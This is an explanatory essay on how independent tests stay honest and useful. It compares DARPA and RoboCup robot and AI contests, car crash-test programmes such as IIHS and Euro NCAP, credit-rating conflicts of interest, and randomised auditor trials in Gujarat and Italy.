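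Zhang and colleagues therefore say that they cannot tell from a low score whether a method was weak or the system had an outage. For comparison, they ran some standard tools on the planted flaws in a laboratory. A common automated bug-finding method found 34 of the 63, and two simple AI repair programs fixed 31 and 33. A system that ran these methods reliably for all 143 hours would have finished in the top three.

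Whether this is a defect depends on what you want to know. A company that needs a system to run unattended for a week should care a great deal about crashes, but a researcher who wants to know which method finds more flaws learns much less from the ranking.

The post-mortem has its own independence problem. Several members of Team Atlanta co-wrote it, including Taesoo Kim, who directed the work, and a gift from the team helped pay for it. However, the company that organised the contest supplied the data and also co-wrote the paper, and every finalist received draft sections, though only three confirmed them. The paper also reports an embarrassing failure by the winner, whose system silently scored nothing on a whole group of Java tasks. I'm inclined to trust its account of the crashes, which other teams' post-mortems partly support.

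DARPA also required every finalist to publish its system as open-source software within two weeks of the final. Four of the seven did so on the day of the result. The requirement exempted commercial products and anything a team owned before the contest, which made it easier for companies to accept.

### RoboCup, where the competitors help write the rules

The non-profit RoboCup Federation oversees the whole competition. Volunteers run the individual leagues, and most are researchers whose own groups compete or used to compete. Each league's technical committee revises the rules every year, usually to make the tasks harder once the best teams have mastered the old ones.

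In the rescue league, for example, the 2021 executive committee had members from China, Japan, Iran and Australia, and the technical committee had members from Japan, Germany, China and the United States, according to NIST. Members of both committees served fixed terms. A member could still argue for rules that suited their own robot, but would have to persuade colleagues from rival groups in other countries. NIST also had a strong position, since Adam Jacoff chaired the organising committee and his colleague Ann Virts sat on the technical one.

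DARPA let competitors comment on the rules but made the final decisions itself. It published draft scoring rules for the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) for comment in December 2023. Trail of Bits, the eventual runner-up, responded publicly in *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024), and the organisers revised the semifinal after collecting feedback. DARPA issued a new version of the final's scoring guide on 6 June 2025, twenty days before the scored round.

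A sponsor with no robot of its own has less reason to bias the rules, but it can change them without the teams' agreement, as the Momaro team found. Competitors who set the rules are more likely to notice an unfair one before it takes effect, but they also stand to gain from one.

RoboCup's Standard Platform League goes further than DARPA did with Atlas. Every team has to use the same model of robot, for many years a small humanoid called the NAO, and may not modify it, so a team can win only through better software. The league also expects teams to share what they learn, and strong teams have published their code after the season, which lets newcomers start from a working system. A leading team gives up part of its advantage by sharing its code, which is easier for a university than for a company with a product to sell.

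### How RoboCupRescue serves as a trial run for NIST's tests

Jacoff founded RoboCupRescue in 2000 with Tadokoro, the engineer behind the Quince robot. Nelson and Enright (2016), in *ASTM Subcommittee, Competitions and New NIST Facility Support Robot Standards*, trace the idea to the 1995 Kobe earthquake. Teams drive robots through a maze built from NIST's test apparatus, look for simulated victims and draw maps.

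Competitions help NIST because a new test has to be tried on many different robots, and no single laboratory could build them all. A single competition can provide up to 100 trials, with robot designs that NIST's engineers might never have thought of. Teams in the international championship must also repeat the same task ten times, which gives NIST data on reliability that a single run would not.

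The competition also spreads the tests, and people who run the trials there learn how to run them at home. For the 2017 championship in Nagoya, the local hosts bought and built all the equipment for more than 35 ground and aerial tests in a 400-square-metre maze. They planned to move it afterwards to a permanent test site in Fukushima. New facilities in Japan, Korea and Thailand brought the number of sites worldwide to 15.

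Some of the robots reach real users, though it can take years. Soon after the Nagoya event, the Washington transit police came to NIST for training and brought two newly bought robots, a model that had won an award at RoboCupRescue eleven years earlier, in 2006. Their bomb squad could practise on the same tests that the robot's developers had used.

### How much a final can measure

The three DARPA finals differed in almost everything except how few scored attempts each team had:

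| | Robotics Challenge, 2015 | Subterranean Challenge, 2021 | AI Cyber Challenge, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finalists | 23 | 8 with real robots | 7 |
| Secret until the day | One task in eight | The course | The software and its flaws |
| Scored attempts per team | Two, the better one counting | One | One |
| Winner | 8 of 8 tasks | 23 of 40 objects | 392.8 points |
| Runner-up | 8 of 8, six minutes slower | 23 of 40, last find later | 219.4 points |

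The 40 objects and 63 flaws are not independent trials. A robot that breaks down in the first tunnel misses every object beyond it, and a system that crashes misses every flaw that arrives afterward. For judging reliability, each team in the last two contests had closer to one trial, whereas NIST asks for up to 30 repetitions of a single task.

A second attempt can change a robot's result considerably, as it did for IHMC's robot at the 2015 Finals. On the first day, the robot fell twice and scored six points, according to CIO's *Battle of the bots*. One fall happened while it was crossing debris, which a team member told CIO was one of the first tasks the team had mastered. The next day, it completed all eight tasks with a hip still damaged from the falls.

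A team's speed also varies between runs. In the final of the Avatar XPRIZE, a contest for remotely operated robots, two teams completed every task on both test days. *The $10 Million ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition Advanced Immersive Telepresence Systems* (2023) reports that they were 29% and 11% faster on the second day. In DARPA's contest, KAIST beat IHMC by about 12%. The two contests used different robots and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but IHMC could plausibly have won on another day.

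Teams also prepare for the contest, which may differ from the job the sponsor wants done. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a duplicate demonstration of a flaw didn't reduce a system's accuracy, so all seven teams programmed their systems to submit each new demonstration as soon as possible. Theori took more risks with its submissions and lost 16.3 points to the accuracy factor. It finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, so without the penalty it would have placed second and won $1.5 million more. A company using Theori's system could have chosen more cautious settings.

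DARPA never planned to continue the Robotics Challenge after June 2015, so a new robot maker in 2016 couldn't run the same course and compare its time with KAIST's. About a month after the Finals, Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* called the whole contest a failure.

DARPA defends such events by saying it holds them "to prove the possible". They can do that, because one robot completing all eight tasks once shows that a robot can do it, even if many others fall over. But the same result is weak evidence for buying KAIST's robot instead of IHMC's, and almost no evidence of how often either would succeed.

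### More runs, and courses that last

One remedy is to repeat the whole mission. CSIRO, the Australian research agency whose team lost the underground tie-break, later adapted the Subterranean Challenge at its own site in Brisbane. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) describes twelve half-hour missions over three days, four on each of three layouts, with 16 objects to find in each mission. Their positions changed between layouts so that operators couldn't memorise them. Repeating missions gives a much better idea of how much results vary. But CSIRO was testing its own robots on its own course, so this was a first-party test, and giving eight rival teams twelve missions each would be expensive.

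RoboCupRescue devised a cheaper remote format when the pandemic prevented it from holding the 2021 championship in person. Teams could build the simpler tests at home, film as many trials as they liked and submit the videos. The league planned to require particular camera views and visible clocks, and rival teams would check one another's scores. Organisers would then watch the best teams live by video link before giving awards. Teams could spend their travel money on robots and test equipment instead.

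Home trials bring back some of the problems that contests are meant to solve, because each team builds its own apparatus and chooses when to film. If only the best trials counted, a team that submitted many could also get an inflated score by luck. The league's proposal to base awards on an average over several trials, with live checks, addresses much of this.

The other remedy is to keep the test course after the contest. RoboCupRescue leaves its equipment with the hosts, and anyone can build another copy from NIST's designs. The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) has a digital equivalent, a public archive of the finalists' systems, the challenges and the software that ran the contest. In principle, anyone with enough disk space could now rerun the losing systems and see how they do.

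An exact rerun is difficult in practice because the systems depended on commercial AI models, which companies update and withdraw. When Zhang and colleagues tested a coding agent against the planted flaws, they had to use the closest model version still available. DARPA had also not yet released some of the contest data when they wrote. They suggest that future organisers record much more of what each system does and enter a simple system of their own alongside the teams. The organisers could then see whether teams failed a task because it was hard or because their systems crashed.

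Publishing the flaws also makes them less useful for testing new models. The organisers wrote most of them by hand so that no model would have been trained on the answers, which are now on the internet. The archive is still useful for checking what happened in 2025, but a new model that finds all 63 flaws may just be repeating the published answers.

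## How do crash-test programmes stay independent of carmakers?

Crash-test programmes don't need a carmaker's consent, because anyone can buy a car from a dealer and crash it, though the maker's help is useful. This gives them more freedom than DARPA contests, which can rank only the teams that enter, or NIST, which can test only the robots that makers bring.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, started the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) in 1979, according to the trade magazine WardsAuto. American insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit. Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, adopted the American model in the 1990s. Its members are mostly governments, motoring clubs and insurance bodies.

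All three programmes publish their ratings for car buyers, including the low ones, and name the model. Euro NCAP awards zero to five stars, and IIHS uses four grades (good, acceptable, marginal and poor). The ratings are separate from the law, so a car that is legal to sell can still get a low rating.

### Who pays and who is in charge

NHTSA is part of the federal government, which protects it from commercial pressure better than from political pressure. Michiel van Ratingen, Euro NCAP's secretary general, told WardsAuto that NHTSA is "hamstrung" because its decisions have to pass through Congress. He runs another programme and has reason to prefer its structure, but the age of some American test equipment supports his claim. According to IIHS's *About our tests*, the barrier that NHTSA drives into the side of a car dates from the early 1980s and resembles the front of a 1970s car. It sits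 below the dummies' heads, so the test misses much of the danger from taller vehicles. IIHS started its own side test in 2003, with a barrier as tall as an SUV.

The two American programmes also run different frontal tests. NHTSA crashes the full width of the car into a rigid wall at 35 mph, which puts most of the demand on seat belts and airbags. In its moderate overlap test, IIHS crashes 40% of the car's width into a deformable barrier at 40 mph, which puts more demand on the structure. A carmaker that prepared for only one test could do badly on the other.

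More than 100 insurers fund IIHS, and IIHS's *Membership* explains that each pays in proportion to its premiums. IIHS (2026) lists 35 directors, of whom 34 come from insurers and their trade associations and the other is the institute's president, David Harkey. Insurers have a stake in the results, because they pay out less when cars protect people better. But they save that money whether Ford or Toyota builds the safer car, so a carmaker has little reason to suspect them of favouring its rival.

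IIHS writes its own test procedures and has crashed cars at its own research centre in Virginia since 1992. Euro NCAP also writes its own procedures but sends the cars to outside laboratories. Its governance is more complicated than that of IIHS.

Euro NCAP's *How safe is your car?* lists sixteen members, none of them carmakers. Nine are government bodies, such as the British and Dutch transport ministries. Three are motoring organisations and two are insurers' research bodies. The other two are a consumer group and DEKRA, a German inspection company. According to Euro NCAP, full members sit on the steering committee that guides the testing programme, and members can attend the technical working groups.

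However, some of the people who govern Euro NCAP have ties to its laboratories. Two members, DEKRA and the German motoring club ADAC, run laboratories that test cars for the programme. In October 2024, Euro NCAP elected Céline Vallaude president for two years (Euro NCAP, 2024). She represented the French ecology ministry but worked at UTAC, another of the test laboratories. These ties give Euro NCAP no obvious reason to prefer one carmaker to another, but they could make it reluctant to upset carmakers in general, since carmakers sponsor tests that bring the laboratories work.

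### Buying the car without asking

IIHS buys its test cars from dealers "just like an ordinary consumer". Euro NCAP generally does the same with models already on sale, and it buys them anonymously. According to Euro NCAP's *The Car Selection Explained*, once the cars are at the laboratory, Euro NCAP gives the maker their identification numbers and asks it to confirm the specification. If the maker has changed a part since it built those cars, it may ask the laboratory to fit the current one.

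A car that has not reached dealers is harder to get without the maker's help, so Euro NCAP picks cars at random at the factory or draws identification numbers at random from a list the maker provides. Since a dishonest maker could put specially built cars on the list, Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025) bans prototype parts. If an inspector finds one, Euro NCAP orders a new test at the maker's expense. For that maker's next two models, it also stops using lists and picks the test cars at least a month after customers start receiving them. If the maker refuses to pay for the new test, Euro NCAP can fund it, and it publishes what the inspector found.

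The maker also cannot choose a luxury version for the test, because Euro NCAP starts from the best-selling version in Europe. It counts only safety equipment that is standard across the whole range, and excludes equipment that requires a paid subscription. A maker can request a second rating for cars with an optional safety pack, but it must commit to fitting the pack to at least half the cars it sells while the rating is valid.

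Parts of the Euro NCAP assessment depend on technical data that only the carmaker has. If a Euro NCAP member is paying for the test and the carmaker doesn't supply the data, the car scores nothing for those parts. A carmaker also can't keep a weak car out of testing, because a member that considers the car important can nominate it, whereas a weak maker in Grossman and Milgrom's theory can stay out.

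Many carmakers pay for the test themselves. According to an older version of Euro NCAP's rules, they often want the results published at a particular time, such as the car's public launch. Under the current rules, a carmaker that sponsors a new model must accept publication within six months of the first deliveries. After that, a Euro NCAP member can take over an unrated model.

Buyers are also likely to notice a missing rating, because most cars have one. Van Ratingen's *Euro NCAP and the New Era of Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2025) reports that 78% of new cars registered in the EU and UK in the third quarter of 2025 had a valid rating, 16% had a rating that had expired after six years, and only 2% had never been tested. Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing* puts the share with a valid rating at about 90%, which is hard to reconcile with van Ratingen's figures. Euro NCAP advises companies to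 buy only five-star cars with ratings no more than three years old, so a maker whose car gets four stars could lose an order for hundreds of cars. In the United States, insurers can display IIHS ratings on their own websites and apps.

### From outsiders' test to sales requirement

According to RAC's *What is Euro NCAP?*, the British transport ministry and the Transport Research Laboratory launched Euro NCAP in 1996. Euro NCAP says it grew out of public concern that legal safety standards weren't keeping up with technology or with the dangers on the road. Carmakers were not members, and a car that met every legal requirement could now get a poor public score.

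Carmakers now seek the ratings in large numbers. Euro NCAP's *InReview 2025* counts 108 new cars from more than 50 brands, the most in any year since crash testing began in 1997. The newcomers included Togg from Turkey and several Chinese electric brands, and Euro NCAP held its first viewing for manufacturers in China. It describes its ratings as increasingly essential for competing in Europe. It has an interest in saying this because it sells tests, but a brand that few Europeans know does have a lot to gain from five stars, as Japanese carmakers once did from *Consumer Reports*. Euro NCAP attributes the record partly to the announcement of stricter rules for 2026, so some makers probably wanted to be rated under the old rules.

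Budget brands still have reason to object when the tests get tougher, because every revision can add equipment that buyers of a cheap car have to pay for, whether or not they want it. Luke Broad, Dacia's UK brand director, told Auto Express for *What is Euro NCAP?* that the company knows its cars are safe and that they meet or exceed all the necessary requirements. Euro NCAP exists because its founders did not think the legal requirements were enough.

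American makers' cars also did badly in IIHS's early tests. In 1995, about half of the vehicles in the first frontal tests earned marginal or poor ratings, according to IIHS's *Who we are*. Since the 2013 model year, nearly all have earned good ratings in that test. When IIHS introduced a harder frontal test in 2012, most vehicles at first earned marginal or poor ratings, then improved.

Carmakers have recently responded the same way with individual models. The redesigned 2025 Nissan Kicks got a poor rating in the frontal test that now includes a dummy in the back seat. IIHS (2026) reports that Nissan then changed the rear seat belts, and that cars built after June 2026 earn a good rating. A seat latch on an MG 3 failed during a Euro NCAP test. MG redesigned the latch and began what Euro NCAP calls "a market action" for cars customers already owned.

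### When the maker pays, or runs the test itself

A full Euro NCAP assessment uses at least six cars and costs several hundred thousand euros. Whoever nominates the car normally pays. Each of the sixteen members has to sponsor at least one car a year, so members had to sponsor only 16 of the 108 cars in 2025. Members can sponsor more and can share costs with carmakers, but carmakers probably paid for a large part of the rest.

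The sponsor also normally chooses the laboratory, so a laboratory with a reputation for harsh treatment might lose business, even though every laboratory follows the same procedures. Euro NCAP has the final say and does not let any brand use the same laboratory more than three times in a row. It accredits eleven European laboratories, and Chinese laboratories can do part of the work if a European one supervises (Euro NCAP, 2026). Rotation makes it harder for a brand and a laboratory to become too comfortable with each other, although a laboratory can still hope to get the brand back later.

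Carmakers can watch the preparations and check that they are happy with the set-up, but they have to ask the laboratory staff to make any changes. Euro NCAP (2025) forbids them from adjusting anything themselves that would influence the result, such as the position of a dummy. A misplaced camera can similarly spoil a comparison of robots, so makers have good reason to inspect the set-up but shouldn't adjust it themselves.

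A maker that wants a new test because it dislikes a result has to find the cause of the problem, show that its remedy is sound, put the remedy into production and arrange to update the cars it has already sold. It also pays for the new test, unless the laboratory made the mistake, in which case the laboratory pays. These terms are sensible because a maker gets a better score only by improving the car for everyone who owns one. However, the new result replaces the old one, which Euro NCAP does not publish, so buyers may not learn from the rating that the car first failed.

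IIHS buys most of its own test cars, though a maker that requests a test outside the regular schedule reimburses IIHS for the vehicle. IIHS also accepts some tests that makers run themselves, which are first-party tests under the ISO/IEC definitions even if IIHS publishes the rating. IIHS's *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024) says accepting these tests gets ratings to consumers, and into advertisements, soon after a new design goes on sale.

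When a carmaker submits its own crash-test result, IIHS requires video, photographs, measurements of how far the structure pushed into the cabin, and the readings from the dummies' sensors over time. It also limits which tests each maker can submit. An established maker can submit most of the crash tests for a redesign of a model that IIHS has rated before. For a completely new model, IIHS must run the harder frontal test on the driver's side. A maker with no track record at IIHS can submit only the passenger-side version of that test, and only after its car has earned a good rating on the driver's side in a test that IIHS ran. IIHS does not accept any maker's results for its updated moderate overlap test or for headlights.

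This is a reasonable way to save money, because IIHS gives carmakers more freedom as it learns how far it can trust them. But once IIHS has settled a rating, it destroys the detailed data and keeps only summary figures. That reassures carmakers worried about trade secrets. It also means nobody can go back to IIHS's files five years later to check a rating that looks suspicious.

### Do people in better-rated cars survive more often?

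IIHS has compared its ratings with deaths on the road, which NIST has not been able to do for robots. In one analysis, it used 14 years of crash data on cars rated in its original moderate overlap test. The driver of a car rated good was 46% less likely to die in a head-on crash with a similar vehicle than the driver of one rated poor. In a collision between a pickup and a small car, the pickup's weight protects its driver whatever its rating, so without the restriction to similar vehicles, a difference in deaths could reflect weight rather than the rating.

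The results for side crashes are more detailed. IIHS analysed ten years of data on crashes that hit the driver's side, and gives the reduction in the driver's risk of death for each grade. The last column applies those percentages to a group of crashes that would kill 100 drivers of poor-rated cars:

| Side rating | Risk of death compared with a poor rating | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | – | 100 |
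| Marginal | 49% lower | 51 |
| Acceptable | 64% lower | 36 |
| Good | 70% lower | 30 |

Most of the benefit comes from avoiding the bottom grade. Moving from poor to marginal prevents 49 deaths in this example, while moving from acceptable to good prevents six. A carmaker advertising a top rating has little incentive to point this out.

The link is much weaker for the harder frontal test introduced in 2012, in which only a quarter of the car's width hits the barrier. Drivers of cars with a good rating were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with a poor one. That figure covers all frontal crashes, including many unlike the test, so it was likely to be smaller than the 46%.

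Nobody assigned drivers to cars at random in any of these studies. People who buy cars with good ratings may also be more likely to wear seat belts or less likely to speed. If so, some of the difference would come from the drivers, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the researchers adjusted for this. Cars with good ratings may also be newer and safer in ways that the test doesn't measure. Still, drivers would have to differ greatly to account for all of a 70% reduction, and there is a plausible physical reason for it, since side airbags and stronger door pillars reduce the injuries that the test measures.

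The studies also compare only drivers who were in crashes, so they cannot show that good-rated cars crash less often. They leave out passengers, and IIHS later found that rear-seat protection had fallen behind front-seat protection, so it added the rear dummy in 2022. Frontal ratings can't be used to compare a small car with a large SUV either, because each car's weight determines how severe its test is.

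The figures come from tests in which nearly every new car now earns a good rating. They are strong evidence that the original tests measured something real, but they don't help anyone choose between two new cars. IIHS has since made the side test harder, with a heavier barrier, a higher speed and 82% more energy. It dropped its roof-strength test in 2022 because nearly every vehicle was getting the top grade.

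Euro NCAP has the same problem, with 98% of the cars it tested in 2025 earning at least four stars. It now revises its requirements every three years, and it shows the test year beside each rating because five stars from 2018 don't mean the same thing as five from 2026.

Van Ratingen also credits Euro NCAP with helping to save an estimated 135,000 lives. That figure is less trustworthy than the IIHS comparisons because it depends on how many people would have died without Euro NCAP, which is very hard to estimate when traffic laws, roads and medical care have also changed.

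### Testing cars that brake and steer themselves

Crash-test programmes once measured only what a crash did to the car and the dummies. They now also test software that monitors the road and acts on what it detects. This is the closest they have come to testing embodied AI, meaning AI that senses and acts through a physical body.

IIHS began rating automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when it detects an imminent collision, in 2013. A newer version of the test adds a motorcycle and a lorry trailer as targets. IIHS says that more than 77% of the 2026 models it had tested when it announced this year's award criteria were acceptable or good. IIHS and NHTSA added to the pressure from ratings by persuading carmakers to promise to fit the technology as standard. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that all 20 participating makers have kept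 that promise.

Partial automation is harder to rate. These systems steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver has to keep watching and be ready to take over. A system that drives well most of the time may therefore create a new danger by letting the driver's attention wander. So IIHS's *Partial Driving Automation Safeguards* (2024) rates the safeguards that help drivers use the system properly, rather than how skilfully the car drives.

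In IIHS's first ratings of partial driving automation, 11 of 14 systems from makers including BMW, Ford and Tesla were rated poor, two marginal and one acceptable, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS says first partial driving automation ratings show vehicle manufacturers work* (2024). IIHS ran multiple trials and used a closed track whenever it could. In tests that needed public roads, a second employee sat beside the driver to monitor the traffic and the car's systems, according to Telematics Wire.

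These grades can't be read the same way as the side-impact ratings, because IIHS hasn't shown that drivers of cars with better safeguards die less often. It does have a good argument that inattentive drivers are dangerous. A few months after the grades came out, IIHS (2024) reported little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. The clearest data came from BMW and Nissan cars that had been on the road for years. Harkey compared the technology to power windows and heated seats, which are convenient but don't make a car safer.

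After the test, a maker can also change a car's driving behaviour overnight with a software update, which it can't do to the strength of a steel pillar. The two Tesla systems in the IIHS tests ran software from before a December 2023 recall, so the ratings may already have been out of date for some owners. Updates can also improve a car's grade. BYD's Atto 3 went from "Not Recommended" to "Good" in Euro NCAP's grading of assisted driving after new software and some new hardware.

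Euro NCAP ties each rating to a version of the car's software. The laboratory checks that the car has the version the maker declares to be the latest, and Euro NCAP publishes the version number. Buyers can then see whether their own car runs the tested version, though an updated car may behave differently from the one that was rated.

#### The 2026 rules

Euro NCAP (2025) calls the rules that took effect in 2026 its largest revision since it introduced overall ratings in 2009. The new rules divide safety into four stages. In van Ratingen's outline, protection in a crash still carries half the weight, safe driving and crash avoidance carry 20% each, and rescue after a crash carries 10%. Cars can now earn points for driver monitoring, such as detecting that the driver is looking at a phone or falling asleep.

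The difficulty is the number of situations. A pedestrian may step out from the left or right, by day or at night, in front of a car at any of a dozen speeds. Testing every combination would take too long and cost too much, and near misses can damage the car and the equipment. Euro NCAP therefore gets makers to do part of the work, with three levels of checking:

- In the standard braking and lane-keeping scenarios, the maker predicts how its car will perform, partly from its own simulations, and Euro NCAP verifies the predictions.
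- In extended scenarios, such as hitting a target with only a narrow part of the car's front, Euro NCAP looks at whether the software still works outside the standard cases. It tolerates somewhat worse performance there.
- For bad weather, visual clutter and differences in people's appearance, the maker declares the results from its own road data.

Verified predictions are a clever compromise, because a maker can't be sure which claims Euro NCAP will check and could lose points and be embarrassed if one is false. The makers' own declarations about weather and clutter are much weaker evidence, because outsiders have no independent results to compare them with, yet these are the conditions in which camera-based systems tend to struggle.

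Euro NCAP has also begun to test on ordinary roads. Its testers drive 2,000 km in several countries to check whether cars show the right speed limit. According to ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026), independent checks of this feature had previously been done only on test tracks. Road tests are less repeatable than track tests, but carmakers can't prepare for every faded sign in Europe.

There are no ratings of automated driving yet, but Euro NCAP is considering them for its 2029 revision. Driverless taxis already carry passengers, and IIHS reports that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers do. Waymo built that record by driving on public roads. A new company would have no such record, so its cars most need testing before they reach the road.

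## Who should pay for a test, and who should choose the tester?

Carmakers pay for many of Euro NCAP's tests and normally pick the laboratory, though Euro NCAP can overrule them. On Wall Street, sellers of financial products once chose and paid the agencies that rated those products, with far fewer restraints. This arrangement is known as "issuer-pays".

### What went wrong with credit ratings

Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that wanted to sell a bundle of home loans to investors first paid an agency to rate it. The best rating, AAA, signaled to investors that they were very unlikely to lose money. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that if an agency refused to give a AAA rating, the bank went to another agency. A strict agency therefore lost the fee, and the sale still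 went ahead.

In July 2007, after the housing market began to collapse, the agencies downgraded large numbers of these securities at once. Senate investigators quoted in Insurance Journal (2011) said the downgrades were, perhaps more than any other event, "the immediate trigger for the financial crisis".

The payment system was one significant cause of the bad ratings, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. The agencies also used inaccurate models, chased market share and spent too little on checking old ratings. Buyers added to the pressure for generous ratings, because the law required some banks, insurers and pension funds to hold highly rated assets. Making buyers pay the agencies would therefore have solved only part of the problem.

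*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarises two studies that come closer to isolating the effect of the money. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex mortgage securities more accurately than the more business-minded team that issued the ratings. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency charged the companies and the other charged investors. The ratings differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. We would expect this pattern if fees bias ratings, but the two agencies may have differed in other ways too.

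### A trial with polluting factories

Duflo, Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan avoided that difficulty by running an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, the state's High Court had required highly polluting plants to submit yearly emissions audits. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and take samples.

Under the court's safeguards, auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification over a false report. Yet plants and auditors told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the samples.

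The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed an audit by a private firm, most of them textile factories. They randomly placed 233 plants under new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
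2. A central pool paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew the odds but not which plants the colleges would visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

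Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported pollution with true pollution in both groups.

Under the old rules, the auditors had been inventing results. They reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles from boiler chimneys, but in the repeat readings only 41% were. Most of the auditors' figures were between 75% and 100% of the limit, where an invented number would pass without attracting attention.

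| | Plant chose its auditor | Auditor assigned at random |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particle readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some cheating continued, since auditors still reported far more particle readings just under the limit than the colleges did.

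Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked for plants in both groups. These firms reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, which suggests that the rules did more than attract more honest auditors.

#### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions themselves. Plants under the new rules polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network the four economists belong to, reports a 28% reduction in air and water pollution. In the journal article, though, only water pollution clearly fell.

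The average also depends heavily on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings shrank the estimate by a third to a half, although the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The way the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by up to half, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Plants seem to have cut pollution when an honest report was likely to lead to a penalty. Honest testing of robots or AI agents would similarly change little if no buyer or regulator acted on the results.

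### Which of the four changes mattered?

Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, so they tested the changes as a package. We therefore don't know how much of the 80% came from random assignment, the central pool, the repeat readings or the bonus. The researchers argue that the parts depend on each other. Without random assignment, a plant can still shop for a lenient auditor even if the fee is fixed, and an assigned auditor will still cut corners if the fee doesn't cover the work.

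The evidence about individual parts of the new rules is weaker. Reported pollution at the plants under these rules drifted downward during the first year, then jumped when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests the bonus helped, but something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also seem to have reported more accurately at plants under the old rules after learning that the colleges had checked their work there.

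Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. The researchers estimate that doing the audit properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than faking it, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the old average. An auditor who cared only about that year's profit would have made more by taking the higher fee and continuing to invent numbers.

The best evidence on the choice of auditor comes from Italy, where towns must have accountants review their budgets. Mayors in effect picked these accountants until a reform passed in 2011 introduced a computerised draw from a list. Towns still paid the auditors, under the same pay limits. Each town switched when its auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015, so Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, could compare towns that had switched with those still waiting.

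Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the town they audited and 57% got a second term. Afterwards, both figures were about 1% or lower. Towns with a randomly chosen auditor increased their budget surpluses by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mainly by collecting more property tax.

Besides changing how auditors were chosen, the reform brought in almost 14,000 new auditors, who accounted for much of the improvement in small towns. But large towns, which could draw only auditors with previous municipal experience, also improved. Vannutelli measured the towns' finances, not the accuracy of the auditors' reports, so this is indirect evidence about truthful testing. Still, it suggests that taking away the audited body's choice of auditor helps even when that body still pays for the audit.

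Gujarat has since adopted a similar arrangement statewide. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random, so not even the regulator can choose them. J-PAL says each plant pays a fixed price for its audit, and 3ie, which supported the trial, says academics recheck the auditors' work. Plants pay for their audits again, but they can no longer bargain over the price or replace a strict auditor.

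### Eight other sources of money

A test can also draw its money from someone other than the firm whose product is on the bench. All of these sources have been tried, and each has a weakness:

| Who pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | NHTSA's crash tests | Politicians control the budget and can slow down changes |
| Insurers | IIHS | Insurers save money only on harms they would have to pay for |
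| Buyers or subscribers | Credit ratings for investors | People who haven't paid can use the results once they are public |
| A prize sponsor | DARPA's challenges | The testing usually stops when the contest ends |
| Donors and research funders | The central pool in the Gujarat trial | Grants run out |
| The industry, through a compulsory levy | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees company auditors in the US | Companies still choose and pay their own auditors |
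| Government and industry together | The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | Either side could cut its share if it dislikes the findings |
| The firm itself, through a trust | Meta's Oversight Board, which hears users' appeals about deleted posts | Meta decides whether to add more money |

Of the parties that could pay for testing, insurers have the longest record. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of the German inspection bodies that now check cars and medical devices. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recount this history in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* but doubt that insurers could easily do the same for AI. Unlike a boiler explosion, which damages one brewery, a failure in a widely used AI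 model could cause losses in many places at once. Insurers would also need clear liability laws, since they save nothing by preventing harm that nobody has to pay for.

Koivula and Tlaie add that philanthropy has so far helped fill the funding gap for AI evaluators but is too small and unpredictable to support the whole field.

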